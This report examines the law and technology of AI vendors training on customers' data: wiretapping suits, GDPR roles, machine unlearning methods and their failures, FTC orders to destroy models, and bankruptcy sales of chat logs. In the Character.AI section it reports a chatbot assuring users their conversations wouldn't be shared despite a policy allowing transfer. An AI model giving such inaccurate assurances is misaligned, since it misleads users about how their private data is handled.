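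A federal law, HIPAA, protects health records more strictly. A vendor that handles patient records for a hospital may use them only as its contract and the law permit, and the contract generally can't authorise uses that the hospital itself couldn't make. An exception covers the vendor's own management and administration, but training a product for other customers is hard to fit into it. Vendors usually avoid these limits by de-identifying the records, if the hospital's contract allows it. HIPAA no longer restricts training on the records once 18 listed types of identifier have been removed or an expert has determined that the risk of identification is very small.

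The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In January 2024, its staff wrote that companies selling access to models could break the law by training on customers' data after promising not to. In February, the staff warned companies against adopting looser data practices, such as AI training, and announcing them only through a quiet, retroactive change to their terms.

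Both warnings were posts without legal force, and under new leadership the FTC has since removed some of its earlier posts about AI. But the warnings described how the FTC applies a statute that Congress hasn't changed, so a vendor would be unwise to treat the removal of a post as permission. The FTC acted on the same idea in 2004, when it settled with Gateway Learning, which had promised not to rent out customers' information, then rented it out and rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. A company faces much less risk if it announces a change openly, asks users to choose and doesn't apply the change to data it has already collected.

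### When a vendor becomes an eavesdropper

California's wiretapping statute, the Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967, may worry vendors more, because people can claim $5,000 per violation without proving any loss. Section 631(a) forbids tapping a line, and forbids learning the contents of a message in transit without the consent of everyone involved. Under this section, a party to a conversation doesn't count as eavesdropping on it, and a tape recorder that a business uses on its own calls is only the business's tool. Courts have to decide whether an AI vendor is more like the tape recorder or a third party listening in.

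*Ambriz v. Google* concerns Google's call-centre AI, which can talk to callers itself or transcribe calls and suggest replies to a human agent. Misael Ambriz sued in October 2023, and others joined the case, according to MediaPost's *Google Must Face Privacy Suit Over AI-Powered Assistant*. They had called companies such as Verizon, Hulu and Home Depot, and alleged that nobody told them Google was involved. Google replied that it only provided a software tool to those companies, as FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the “Technological Capability” to Violate California’s Privacy Laws* explains.

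Earlier judges had disagreed about such vendors. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a court treated a vendor that recorded website visits as an extension of its client, because nobody alleged that it used the recordings for itself. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge held that a vendor is a third party if it is capable of using the data for its own purposes, even if it never does so.

On 10 February 2025, Judge Rita Lin followed *Javier* and refused to dismiss a case that callers had brought against Google. The statute treats tapping a line, learning a message's contents and using what one has learned as separate wrongs. Requiring proof in every case that the vendor had used the data would add a condition to the first two that the legislature attached only to the third. The judge therefore considered what Google was able to do with the calls. The callers had adequately alleged that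 it could use them to improve its AI models, so Google might be a third party that needed the callers' consent.

The judge had to accept the allegations as true at this stage (Top Class Actions, 2025), so the ruling doesn't establish that Google trained on anyone's call.

The capability test covers almost any vendor that stores transcripts, since the vendor could train on them. The argument for it is that callers can't see into a vendor's servers, so if they had to show actual use at the outset, most cases would end before the vendor had to disclose anything. The test reduces the value of a no-training promise, because a vendor that makes one may still be technically able to train. A system that discards each call, or one in which only the customer holds the encryption keys, should give better protection.

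A second judge of the same court, Susan Illston, adopted the capability test in *Taylor v. ConverseNow* on 11 August 2025, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). Eliza Taylor had phoned a Domino's to order a pizza and believed she was talking to an employee. She alleged that an AI vendor had recorded her name, address and card details and used such calls to improve its product, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025). Her claim might well have survived the older test too, because she alleged that the vendor had actually used the calls.

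Fifteen days later, a federal appeals court gave vendors another defence. In *Popa v. Microsoft*, it held that a woman whose visit to a pet-supplies website had been tracked couldn't sue in federal court, because she hadn't shown a concrete injury. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* argues that this threatens the dozen or more suits over AI call centres that followed *Ambriz*, since the ability to misuse data may not by itself injure anyone. The threat is limited, though, because card details spoken on the phone are more private than clicks on a shop's website. The rule on injury also applies only in federal courts, so some callers could sue in California's courts instead.

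### Names in the repair notes

For the manufacturer's European records, the answer to who must inform people and who is liable depends on what the vendor does with them.

| | Vendor works only for the manufacturer | Vendor trains for itself with permission | Vendor trains for itself without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's role | Processor | Controller | Controller, under Article 28(10) |
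| Who must inform the people named | Manufacturer | Both | Vendor, for its own training |
| Who is liable | Manufacturer, and the vendor for its own failures | Each for its own part, and possibly for the whole loss | Vendor, and the manufacturer if it shares the blame |

The manufacturer has to tell its technicians and its customers' staff why it uses their data and what kinds of company receive it. If it later decides to let the vendor train on the data, it must tell them before it uses the data for that purpose. Because the vendor received the data from someone else, it normally has to inform the same people within a month. It probably can't reach most of them, so the simplest solution is for the manufacturer to send one notice on behalf of both. The EDPB also suggests leaving a gap between assembling the training data and using it, so that Meier could object while the vendor can still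 remove his records.

A written instruction forbidding training is the manufacturer's best protection if the vendor trains secretly. In a December 2023 ruling on a Lithuanian Covid app, the EU's Court of Justice held that regulators may fine a controller for what a processor does on its behalf, but not for what the processor does for its own purposes. A vague clause that lets the vendor "improve the services" could undo this protection, because a regulator might conclude that the manufacturer had agreed to the training.

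Meier can claim compensation if the training harmed him. If both companies share responsibility, he can recover the whole amount from either, and that company can then seek a contribution from the other. A liability cap in the vendor's contract doesn't bind him, but it may limit how much the manufacturer can recover from the vendor.

If the manufacturer also uses the vendor's AI to answer a fault-reporting line in California, it should tell callers at the start that an outside company is processing the call and whether that company may train on it. Otherwise, callers could sue the vendor for eavesdropping and the manufacturer for helping it.

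## Can what a model has learned be taken out again?

A contract or privacy law may require a vendor to erase what it has learned, but that duty is useful only to the extent that the vendor can carry it out. Researchers use the term "unlearning" for changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training set. How well this works depends mostly on choices the vendor made before training. Removal is easy if the manufacturer's repair notes went into an adapter, but if they went into a model that serves everyone, the only dependable method is to retrain at least part of it. Alternatives that need less computation have a poor record.

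### Exact and approximate unlearning

The natural standard is the model the vendor would have had if it had never used the notes, but there is no single such model. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the records in random order, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore compare probabilities instead of individual models. Let D be all the training data, F the part to remove, A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if, for every set T of possible models,

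Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ T] = Pr[A(D ∖ F) ∈ T]

The left side is the probability of getting a model in T by training on all the data and then unlearning F. The right side is the probability of getting one by training without F from the start.

Approximate unlearning tolerates a small difference. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, describe a formal version with two limits, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). In symbols, for every set T,

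Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D ∖ F) ∈ T] + δ

and the same has to hold with the two probabilities exchanged. The first limit, ε, caps the ratio between the probabilities, and δ allows a small extra gap. If both are zero, unlearning is exact. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, unlearning can make any kind of model at most about 11% likelier than retraining would.

The condition describes a procedure, so nobody can confirm it by inspecting one finished model. Most unlearning methods for language models have no proven ε. A contract that requires a vendor to "unlearn" data without naming a standard therefore commits the vendor to very little.

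### What a vendor can simply delete

Removal is exact when the vendor deletes a stored file or a search-index entry, because neither changed the model's weights. It is also exact when the vendor erases an adapter, the small separate file of weights from fine-tuning, along with any copy of the model that the adapter was merged into. Neither case requires a test to confirm the removal.

Taking a single person's records out of an adapter is more work. If Meier, the technician named in the notes, has his records erased, the vendor has to retrain the adapter from the base model on everyone else's notes. This is practical because fine-tuning datasets are small. But none of this helps if the vendor has trained another model on the adapted model's answers.

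### Why a shared model is different

Suppose the vendor trained its shared model on the manufacturer's notes on Monday and on a rival's on Tuesday. Each training step starts from the weights left by the previous one, so Tuesday's changes depend on Monday's. The vendor could subtract Monday's changes, but Tuesday's would remain, and those were calculated for a model that had already learned from the notes. Restoring a copy saved before Monday's training would completely remove the notes' influence, but the vendor would also lose everything the model learned on Tuesday.

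Retraining a model from scratch without a customer's data is possible but expensive. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) used 512 high-end processors for three days to train a model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards. A vendor with thousands of customers can't repeat that, let alone retrain a much larger model, each time a customer leaves.

### Retraining only part of the model

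Bourtoule and colleagues' solution is to limit in advance how far any record's influence can spread. They call it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. For a vendor with 100,000 records, it could work like this:

1. The vendor divides the records at random into 20 shards of 5,000, with each record in only one shard.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard and passes nothing between them.
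3. Within a shard, it adds the records in slices and saves a copy of the model before each new slice.
4. When a question comes in, all 20 models answer it, and the system takes a majority vote or averages their probabilities.

To delete a record, the vendor finds the shard that contains it, loads the copy of that shard's model saved just before training on the record's slice, and resumes training without the record. The vendor also has to erase the later saved copies, because they were trained on the record. The other 19 models weren't, so they don't need retraining. Slicing saves less time than sharding, speeding up retraining for a single request by at most 1.5 times on average.

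The total cost depends on how many shards the requests fall into. With S equal shards, one random deletion misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/S, and K deletions all miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K)

For the vendor's 20 shards, and leaving slices aside, this gives:

| Deletions handled together | Shards to retrain | Records to train on again |
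|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4,999 |
| 5 | 4.5 | about 22,600 |
| 20 | 12.8 | about 64,100 |
| 60 | 19.1 | about 95,300 |

Twenty requests, or one record in 5,000, affect almost two thirds of the shards. In Bourtoule and colleagues' experiments, the savings disappeared at about three requests per shard, or 60 requests here. Batching helps, because handling 20 requests one at a time would take 20 retrainings instead of about 13. But the GDPR normally gives a company a month to respond, so the vendor can't wait long for a batch to fill.

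These figures assume that requests arrive at random, whereas a departing customer withdraws everything at once. If the manufacturer supplied 5,000 of the records and the vendor scattered them across every shard, all 20 models would need retraining. If the vendor had given the manufacturer its own shard, it could delete that shard's model and keep the rest. With that arrangement, separate requests from 20 of the manufacturer's technicians would require retraining one model instead of an average of 12.8.

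Bourtoule and colleagues tried a milder version of this, grouping records by how likely people in three imaginary countries were to request deletion. Accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 95.7% for random shards. Sorting by customer would probably reduce accuracy more, because each model would be trained on only one firm's machines. In a vote on a noisy pump bearing, 19 models trained on other equipment could outvote the one trained on examples of the fault. The vendor could send the manufacturer's questions only to the manufacturer's model, but then it would be running separate copies, and no customer would benefit from another's data.

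Even random shards work well only on simple tasks. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times as fast, with accuracy less than two points lower. On ImageNet, about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, it handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19 points because each model had too few examples of each category. The loss was much smaller when every model started from one already trained on other images, at about four points on a set of 100 categories with ten shards. Vendors who fine-tune a public base model are in a similar position.

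The guarantee in *Machine Unlearning* also assumes that deletion requests don't depend on what the model produces, as *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out. Someone who asks for deletion because a chatbot repeated their phone number breaks that assumption, since the remaining records then depend partly on random choices made in the earlier training. The 2021 paper restores the guarantee with a modified method that draws each shard independently.

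For language models, SISA also requires running all 20 models for every token of an answer. It has to be in place before training starts, so it can't help with the large shared models that vendors already sell.

### Adjusting the weights afterwards

For those models, researchers have developed cheaper methods that continue training from the existing weights. Gradient ascent, the simplest, runs training in reverse and makes the next word of a repair note less probable. On its own, it tends to damage the rest of the model too, so gradient difference adds a counterweight and minimises

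−Loss(F) + Loss(R)

where Loss(F) is the model's average error on the data to remove and Loss(R) is its average error on data to keep. Another variant keeps the model's predictions on R close to the original model's. Preference optimisation trains the model to answer questions about F with some version of "I don't know". Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, treats F as a set of bad answers and limits how far the model can drift from the original. With task vectors, an engineer trains a copy of the model further on F, works out how its weights changed, and subtracts that change from the original.

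These methods all change the weights until the model gives different answers about a repair note. None of them locates the note in the weights and deletes it, so the information may still be there after the answers change.

### What the tests found

Testers judge an unlearned model by comparing it with one that never had the data, so they need cases small enough to retrain. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, so that no model could know about them from elsewhere. They fine-tuned models on all 4,000 questions, tried to remove two, ten or twenty authors with four methods, and trained comparison models without those authors. They then used a statistical test to compare how strongly each unlearned model and its comparison model preferred true answers to false ones. A p-value below 0.05 means the test detected a difference between the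 two.

When only two authors had to be removed, no method reached a score of 0.05, even with twice as much unlearning. Scores never rose above 0.01 for Llama-2, which has 7 billion weights, and stayed below 0.001 for the smaller Phi-1.5. Some methods scored better when they had more authors to remove, but they ruined the model. One unlearned model ended its answer about an author's career plans with "running running running".

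Later methods did much better on this test. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports 0.99 out of a possible 1.0 for removing two authors, but two authors provide only 40 questions, too few to detect a small difference. The method trains a helper model to retain the unwanted facts and subtracts the helper's predictions from the original model's. The original weights don't change, so anyone who has them still has everything the model learned.

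*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on models with 7 billion weights, using real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It checked whether an unlearned model could recite the text or answer questions about it, and whether anyone could tell that the model had trained on it. Most methods reduced recitation and knowledge to some degree, but only one avoided severe leakage about what had been in the training data.

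Much of that leakage can come from overshooting. A model that has never trained on an article gives the article's words a moderate probability. Too much gradient ascent pushes the probability far below that level, which shows that somebody tried to remove the article. Similarly, if a shared model wrote fluently about every pump except the manufacturer's, a rival could guess whose data had been in it.

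NPO and task vectors were especially good at removing the text, but both sharply reduced the model's general performance. They also worked poorly for large removals and for several removals in a row, both of which a vendor with many customers would face.

By 2025, the measures of unlearning were themselves in doubt. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 models on certain facts and 30 without them, then tested how well 12 measures could tell the two groups apart. ROUGE, a common measure that counts the words an answer shares with the correct one, scored a model with the facts above one without them 79% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They also cite a study in which rephrasing the questions raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold. They ranked eight unlearning methods on ten measures, and SimNPO, a relative of NPO, came first, but they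 warn that the ranking procedure has limitations.

Newer tests look for knowledge that direct questions miss. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) covers facts that a model can still reach through several steps of reasoning, and how easy it is to recover removed knowledge. It describes an earlier test, RWKU, which has 13,131 questions about removed knowledge and 11,379 about neighbouring facts that should survive. It also describes another test, Eval-DU, which checks whether a model can deduce a removed fact from what it retains. If a vendor removed the date on which the manufacturer's pump 4471 failed, the model could still deduce it from the readings of 3 March and the usual 21-day delay.

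According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), existing evaluations mostly rely on indirect measures and don't verify that a model's internal representations have lost the information. Some researchers have started to look inside the models instead. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applies 12 unlearning methods to four models, the largest with 32 billion weights, and examines whether the methods leave a localised change in the models' structure.

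### How removed knowledge comes back

Knowledge that seemed to have been removed has often returned after further training or compression, sometimes even when neither involved the removed data. To save memory, a vendor may compress a model by rounding its weights to fewer digits, which can undo unlearning. If unlearning changed a weight from 0.731 to 0.728, both values round to 0.73, so the change is lost.

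Further training can have a similar effect, because unlearning may only have hidden the information. Dorna and colleagues found that many unlearned models relearned the removed facts faster than a model that had never learned them, which suggests that some of the information remained.

Vendors regularly compress and retrain their models. A vendor could remove the manufacturer's notes from a model in March, pass every test, and release a compressed version in May that reproduces them. A certificate of unlearning should therefore name the version it covers, and the vendor should repeat the tests on each later version.

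Such hiding is easier in mixture-of-experts models, a design many large models use. Each layer contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. *GRIP* (2026) reports that standard unlearning can change the router so that questions no longer reach the experts that hold the information. The experts stay much as they were, and someone who controls the model can force it to use them. *GRIP* restricts changes to the router so that unlearning has to alter the experts.

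### Removal, suppression and legal duties

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that people use "unlearning" for aims that need different methods. Removal concerns which data influenced the model's weights, while suppression concerns what the system produces. A vendor can achieve some suppression with a filter that leaves the weights unchanged. Whether removal or suppression satisfies a legal duty depends on the particular law.

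Suppressing information with a filter can't replace removing it, because the information stays in the model and a user may find a prompt that gets past the filter. Even after the information is removed, the model may produce something similar from what it learned elsewhere. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because those pictures include people's own photographs of the character. Similarly, a shared model retrained without the manufacturer's notes might still recognise the warning signs of a bearing failure, having learned them from a rival's notes. Users can also put removed information back by including it in a prompt.

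The two aims can conflict, because a filter generally needs some record of a technician's phone number to block it, while the vendor may have a duty to erase that number.

How the GDPR's right to erasure applies to trained models remains in dispute. If Meier objects that the vendor used his notes without a legal basis, retraining without them may be enough, even if the model can still infer things about him, but a filter wouldn't resolve his complaint. By contrast, when people asked Google to remove search results about them, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that Google had to hide the results in the relevant countries, but not necessarily delete the underlying data. Copyright is harder still, because courts decide whether an output is substantially similar to a protected work, and no program can calculate that reliably.

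Bogen and colleagues doubt that the technology will improve much soon. They advise judges and regulators to decide what counts as a reasonable effort for a given purpose rather than expect perfect results. That seems sensible for personal data, where a small amount left in the model may do little harm, but it is less reassuring to a manufacturer whose trade secret stays in a rival's diagnostic tool despite the vendor's reasonable efforts.

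Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal, but later work responds to parts of the argument. Dorna and colleagues accept that measuring unlearning may be as hard as achieving it, and expect methods and measures to improve together once everyone uses the same tests. Shi and colleagues cite the paper on how hard it is to remove data after training, and respond by redesigning the model so that nobody has to search the weights.

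A departing customer is also an easier case than some of those in the paper. Bogen and colleagues rightly say that nobody can list all the training data that contributes to a concept such as Spiderman. But if the vendor labelled the manufacturer's uploads by account, it at least knows which files to leave out when it retrains.

### Designs that plan for removal

A vendor that expects customers to leave can choose a design that keeps their contributions apart, or one that limits what any record contributes.

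| Design | To remove one customer | To remove one record | What customers gain from one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters | Erase the adapter | Retrain the adapter | Nothing |
| Removable modules | Drop the module | Retrain the module | The use of one another's modules |
| Differentially private training | Retrain the model | Retrain the model, or accept a small trace | General patterns |

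Separate adapters allow the cleanest removal. They also help an investigator, because the vendor can take an adapter out of service and keep a sealed copy as evidence. Unlearning in a shared model changes the weights that produced the diagnosis, so the vendor would have to keep the old version for an investigator, and that version still carries the data's influence.

FlexOlmo, by Shi and colleagues, lets customers contribute to a shared model without pooling their data. It begins with a model trained on public text. Each data owner copies the model's feedforward sub-networks, which serve as experts, and trains this copy, or module, on its own machines while everything else stays frozen. The owner also trains a short list of numbers that the router uses to choose which tokens to send to the module. A coordinator then combines the modules into a mixture-of-experts model without seeing anyone's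 data. To remove an owner's contribution, the coordinator deletes its module and its list of numbers.

FlexOlmo's use of separate modules reduces quality moderately. On 24 tasks, a version with modules for mathematics, code and educational text scored 47.8 on average, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together scored 51.5, but only 46.3 when limited to FlexOlmo's computing budget, which was enough for half the data. In a larger version, removing the news module made the model worse at writing news and left its other scores nearly unchanged. A version running three modules together needed 2.5 times as much computation per answer as an ordinary model with 7 billion weights.

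A module can leak its training data while it is in place. Shi and colleagues gave their models the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and sampled ten continuations of each. They recovered 0.7% of the documents from the combined model and 1.6% from a model trained on the mathematics data alone, compared with 0.1% from a model not trained on them. They recommend differentially private training for owners with sensitive data.

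FlexOlmo's guarantee of complete removal is also slightly weaker if the coordinator takes an optional last step, which tunes the router on public texts chosen to resemble each owner's private data. The choice of texts slightly affects the router's numbers for all the modules, so the coordinator should repeat the tuning after an owner leaves. Skipping the step lowered the average score by about one point, to 46.7.

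Removal is this simple only because FlexOlmo freezes the parts that all owners share. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) merges finished models and averages the parts outside the experts. Removing an expert leaves its model's contribution in that average, and the paper recommends keeping the average only where perfect unlearning isn't necessary. Removal is harder in ordinary mixture-of-experts models. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) shows that in the DeepSeek and Qwen families, the data to be removed activates many experts at once. A vendor therefore can't remove that data just by dropping one expert.

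Developers may be able to add removable parts later. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into extra experts, which a developer can keep for authorised users and cut out of the public version. Cutting them out and then applying a light round of conventional unlearning removed about as much hazardous knowledge as the strongest existing methods, with almost no loss of general ability. The extra round suggests that some of the knowledge had stayed outside those experts. A customer's records might be harder to gather into separate experts than the hazardous knowledge the paper deals with.

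For the manufacturer, an adapter is still the better choice. Shi and colleagues trained each module on 50 billion tokens, while twenty years of repair notes might come to only 50 million. Modules make more sense for a group of hospitals or publishers with very large collections.

Differential privacy limits the effect of any one record in advance. It uses the same inequality as approximate unlearning, but compares training with a record to training without it. At each step, the training program caps how much any single example can change the model and then adds random noise, so that nobody can tell with confidence whether a particular example was in the training data. Bourtoule and colleagues don't count this as unlearning, because each record still has a small effect. Setting ε to zero would remove that effect, but the model would then learn nothing from its data.

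Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), a model with a billion weights, this way from the start, with ε at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. This means that a result with a 1% chance when a given sequence is left out of training could have at most about a 7.4% chance when it is included. Google tested roughly a million training samples and found no memorisation, whereas it detected some in every earlier Gemma model. But VaultGemma performed much worse than the ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size, scoring 39 against 61 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and 11 against 40 on TriviaQA, a test of facts. Google describes the result as similar to non-private models from about five years earlier.

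The *VaultGemma* report warns that private fine-tuning leaves the data in the base model unprotected. This needn't worry the manufacturer, whose notes would enter only during fine-tuning. A bigger problem is that the guarantee applies to single sequences. Fifty million tokens make nearly 49,000 sequences, and the guarantee weakens quickly for groups of them. For a group of ten, the limit on the ratio rises from e^2, about 7.4, to e^20, about 485 million, which is too high to be useful in practice. Differential privacy can keep a model from reproducing one of Meier's notes, but it allows the model to learn whatever thousands of notes have in common, including the signs that a pump is about to fail.

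## What can courts and regulators do with logs and models that already exist?

Vendors can't reliably remove one set of records from a trained model, so a regulator that finds unlawful training may order the company to destroy the whole model. In the United States, the FTC has done this several times since 2019. A bankruptcy court, by contrast, faces pressure to preserve models and logs, because they may be most of what a failed AI company has left to pay its creditors. The court has to decide whether the company can sell them despite the promises it made when it collected the data.

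### Orders to destroy models

In the cases below, the FTC required the company to give up both the data and what it had built with the data.

| Company and year | What it did, according to the FTC | What it had to destroy besides the data |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Took Facebook data through a personality quiz that promised not to collect names | Any work product that came even partly from the data, including algorithms and equations |
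| Everalbum, 2021 | Misled users of its photo app about face recognition and trained its own system on their photos | Models and algorithms developed even partly with users' biometric information |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Collected children's data through a diet app without proper parental consent | Models and algorithms developed even partly with personal information from children under 13 |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Used face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves | Data, models and algorithms derived even partly from the images |
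| Gravy Analytics, 2025 | Sold location data without checking that people had consented | Products developed with its past location data |

The Everalbum and Kurbo orders apply to any model that the company developed "in whole or in part" with the data. The FTC therefore only needs to show that the company used the data in training, not that the model memorised a face or a child's diet, or that the data improved the model. This avoids the question of whether weights contain a copy of their training data, on which the Munich and London courts disagreed.

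Companies prove compliance mainly through sworn statements. Everalbum had 90 days to destroy its models and then had to confirm this under penalty of perjury. The FTC can demand records for years afterwards, and a company that breaks an order risks a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation. But the orders don't require an outside expert to confirm that the models are gone or to look for copies. Rite Aid also had to tell third parties that held its images to delete the images and anything built from them, so the FTC was relying on companies that had not signed the settlement.

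The FTC's power to impose this remedy is largely untested. Cambridge Analytica had already shut down and never answered the complaint, and the other four companies settled.

### Is destruction a proportionate remedy?

The main argument for destroying a model is that a company shouldn't profit from breaking the law. Everalbum paid no fine, so losing its models was the main penalty. WW paid $1.5 million, which a large vendor could treat as the price of good training data. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, adds that later changes to a model don't settle whether it still holds traces of unlawfully used data, and don't remove the commercial benefit the company gained. The poor record of approximate unlearning supports the first point. The threat of losing a model also gives vendors a reason to keep customers' data apart, because a vendor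 that trained a separate adapter for each customer would lose only the adapter trained on the misused data.

But the phrase "in whole or in part" has no lower limit. An order with this wording would require the vendor to destroy a shared model even if, as in the earlier example, the repair notes it had no right to use made up only 0.0005% of the training data. Customers who had done nothing wrong would lose the system they rely on and could no longer use any adapters they had trained for it.

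It is harder to verify that a company has deleted a model than that it has given up most other property. An employee can copy a file of weights in minutes, and a vendor can train a new model on the old one's answers before deleting it. It is unclear whether wording like the Everalbum order's would cover the new model, which was not trained directly on the original data. A dishonest company might not comply, and there is little chance that anyone would notice.

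Destroying a model also prevents investigators from rerunning it. FTC orders often let companies keep data that a court, a law or a government agency requires, but someone has to ask before the data is destroyed.

The remedy fits the cases in which the FTC has used it, where a company had built a particular product with data it shouldn't have had and few outsiders depended on that product. For a large shared model, a regulator could instead order the vendor to return to a version saved before the unlawful data went in, retrain from there by a fixed date and take on no new customers in the meantime. The court could keep a sealed copy of the version being replaced. European regulators can consider such compromises because Opinion 28/2024 treats erasing a model as one of several possible measures.

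### What a bankrupt company may sell

Under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a company can keep operating while a court supervises how it deals with its debts. Section 363 of the code lets it sell assets "free and clear" of most claims against them. The people with those claims seek payment from the sale proceeds instead.

The rules on personal data come from the failure of Toysmart, an online toy shop that had promised never to share its customers' information. When it collapsed in 2000, it advertised its customer list for sale. The FTC sued, then agreed to a settlement that would have allowed a sale only as part of the whole website, and only to a family-oriented business that accepted the privacy policy. Many states still objected. A subsidiary of Disney, Toysmart's majority owner, paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. Destroying the list solved the problem completely because nobody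 had trained a model on it.

Under a law Congress passed in 2005, if a company's privacy policy forbids transferring personal information to outsiders when it files for bankruptcy, the company can sell that information only if the sale is consistent with the policy or the court approves it. To approve the sale, the court has to hold a hearing, consider the facts and conditions of the sale, and find that nobody has shown it would break other laws. Before the hearing, the US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, appoints a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise the court on the policy, on how the sale could affect customers' privacy for better or worse, and on ways to reduce the harm. The bankrupt company's estate pays the ombudsman, and the court doesn't have to follow the advice.

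Because the test uses the policy in effect on the day of filing, a company that expects to fail can loosen its policy first and then argue that the sale complies with it. Companies also use their policies to argue that no ombudsman is needed. *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy* (2025) recounts that Celsius, a cryptocurrency lender with financial data on about 600,000 customers, did so after its 2022 bankruptcy. Bradley observes in *Privacy Theater in the Bankruptcy Courts* that fear of liability or a damaged reputation may keep a healthy firm from exploiting private data, but that a failing firm has less reason to worry about either.

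When the genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, it proposed a "customer data representative", while the US Trustee and Texas wanted an ombudsman, who would have provided more oversight, according to Foley Hoag's *23andMe Bankruptcy Update* (2025). The court appointed an ombudsman. A group of states then argued in *The States' Objection to the Debtors' Proposed Sale of Customers' Assets* (2025) that a company can't sell genetic data without each customer's express consent. The judge still approved a $305 million sale to a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder, and the non-profit promised to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data.

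That promise made the sale easier to accept, but it didn't end the disputes. Bloomberg Government's *Collateralizing PII* (2025) argues that the law was designed for a different kind of intangible property and gives buyers little of the closure they want. An August 2026 hearing list from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri (2026) supports this, showing that the trust handling 23andMe's remaining affairs was still contesting a claim by California.

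### What Character.AI put up for sale

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. It filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed legal costs, difficulty making a profit and investors' worries about lawsuits, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?*. Families had sued over children's suicides and self-harm, and 46 states and territories were investigating. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

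Character.AI divided its assets into two parts. On 13 October, Disney agreed to pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the licence covers code for training and safety but no user data or finished models. The other part was the business, including the app, brand, models, and users' accounts and chats.

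Character.AI's chats are unusually sensitive. Users confided in characters posing as therapists and doctors. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) lists self-harm, eating disorders and sexual conversations among the topics. The company links each chat to a profile and an IP address, and it gave risk scores to users it had flagged. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to registered minors.

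Character.AI argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the US Trustee called the policy "ambiguous" in a filing of 27 October. The policy permits a transfer of personal information if someone buys the company, but a chatbot on the app, asked whether conversations were private, had answered that it wouldn't share them without the user's explicit permission. The company had also updated the policy on 1 July, while it was looking for a buyer. The Trustee therefore wanted it to produce the earlier versions and show how it had told users about the changes. This is the right request, because the statute focuses on the filing date, and a company could otherwise benefit from changing its policy just before it files.

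Rijo's *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman* (2026) reports that thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia joined the call for an ombudsman. On 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider one but didn't require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The US Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson as ombudsman on 18 November. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), citing North Carolina's attorney general, reports that her review covers AI-related assets as well as accounts and chats. She had 13 days before the auction, very little time to trace how a company trained its models.

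### The $10 million contract

The first bidder for the business was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed on 13 November. The next day, Character.AI named it a "stalking horse", a bidder whose offer sets the minimum for an auction. Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge allowed the bid only if the backer was disclosed. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

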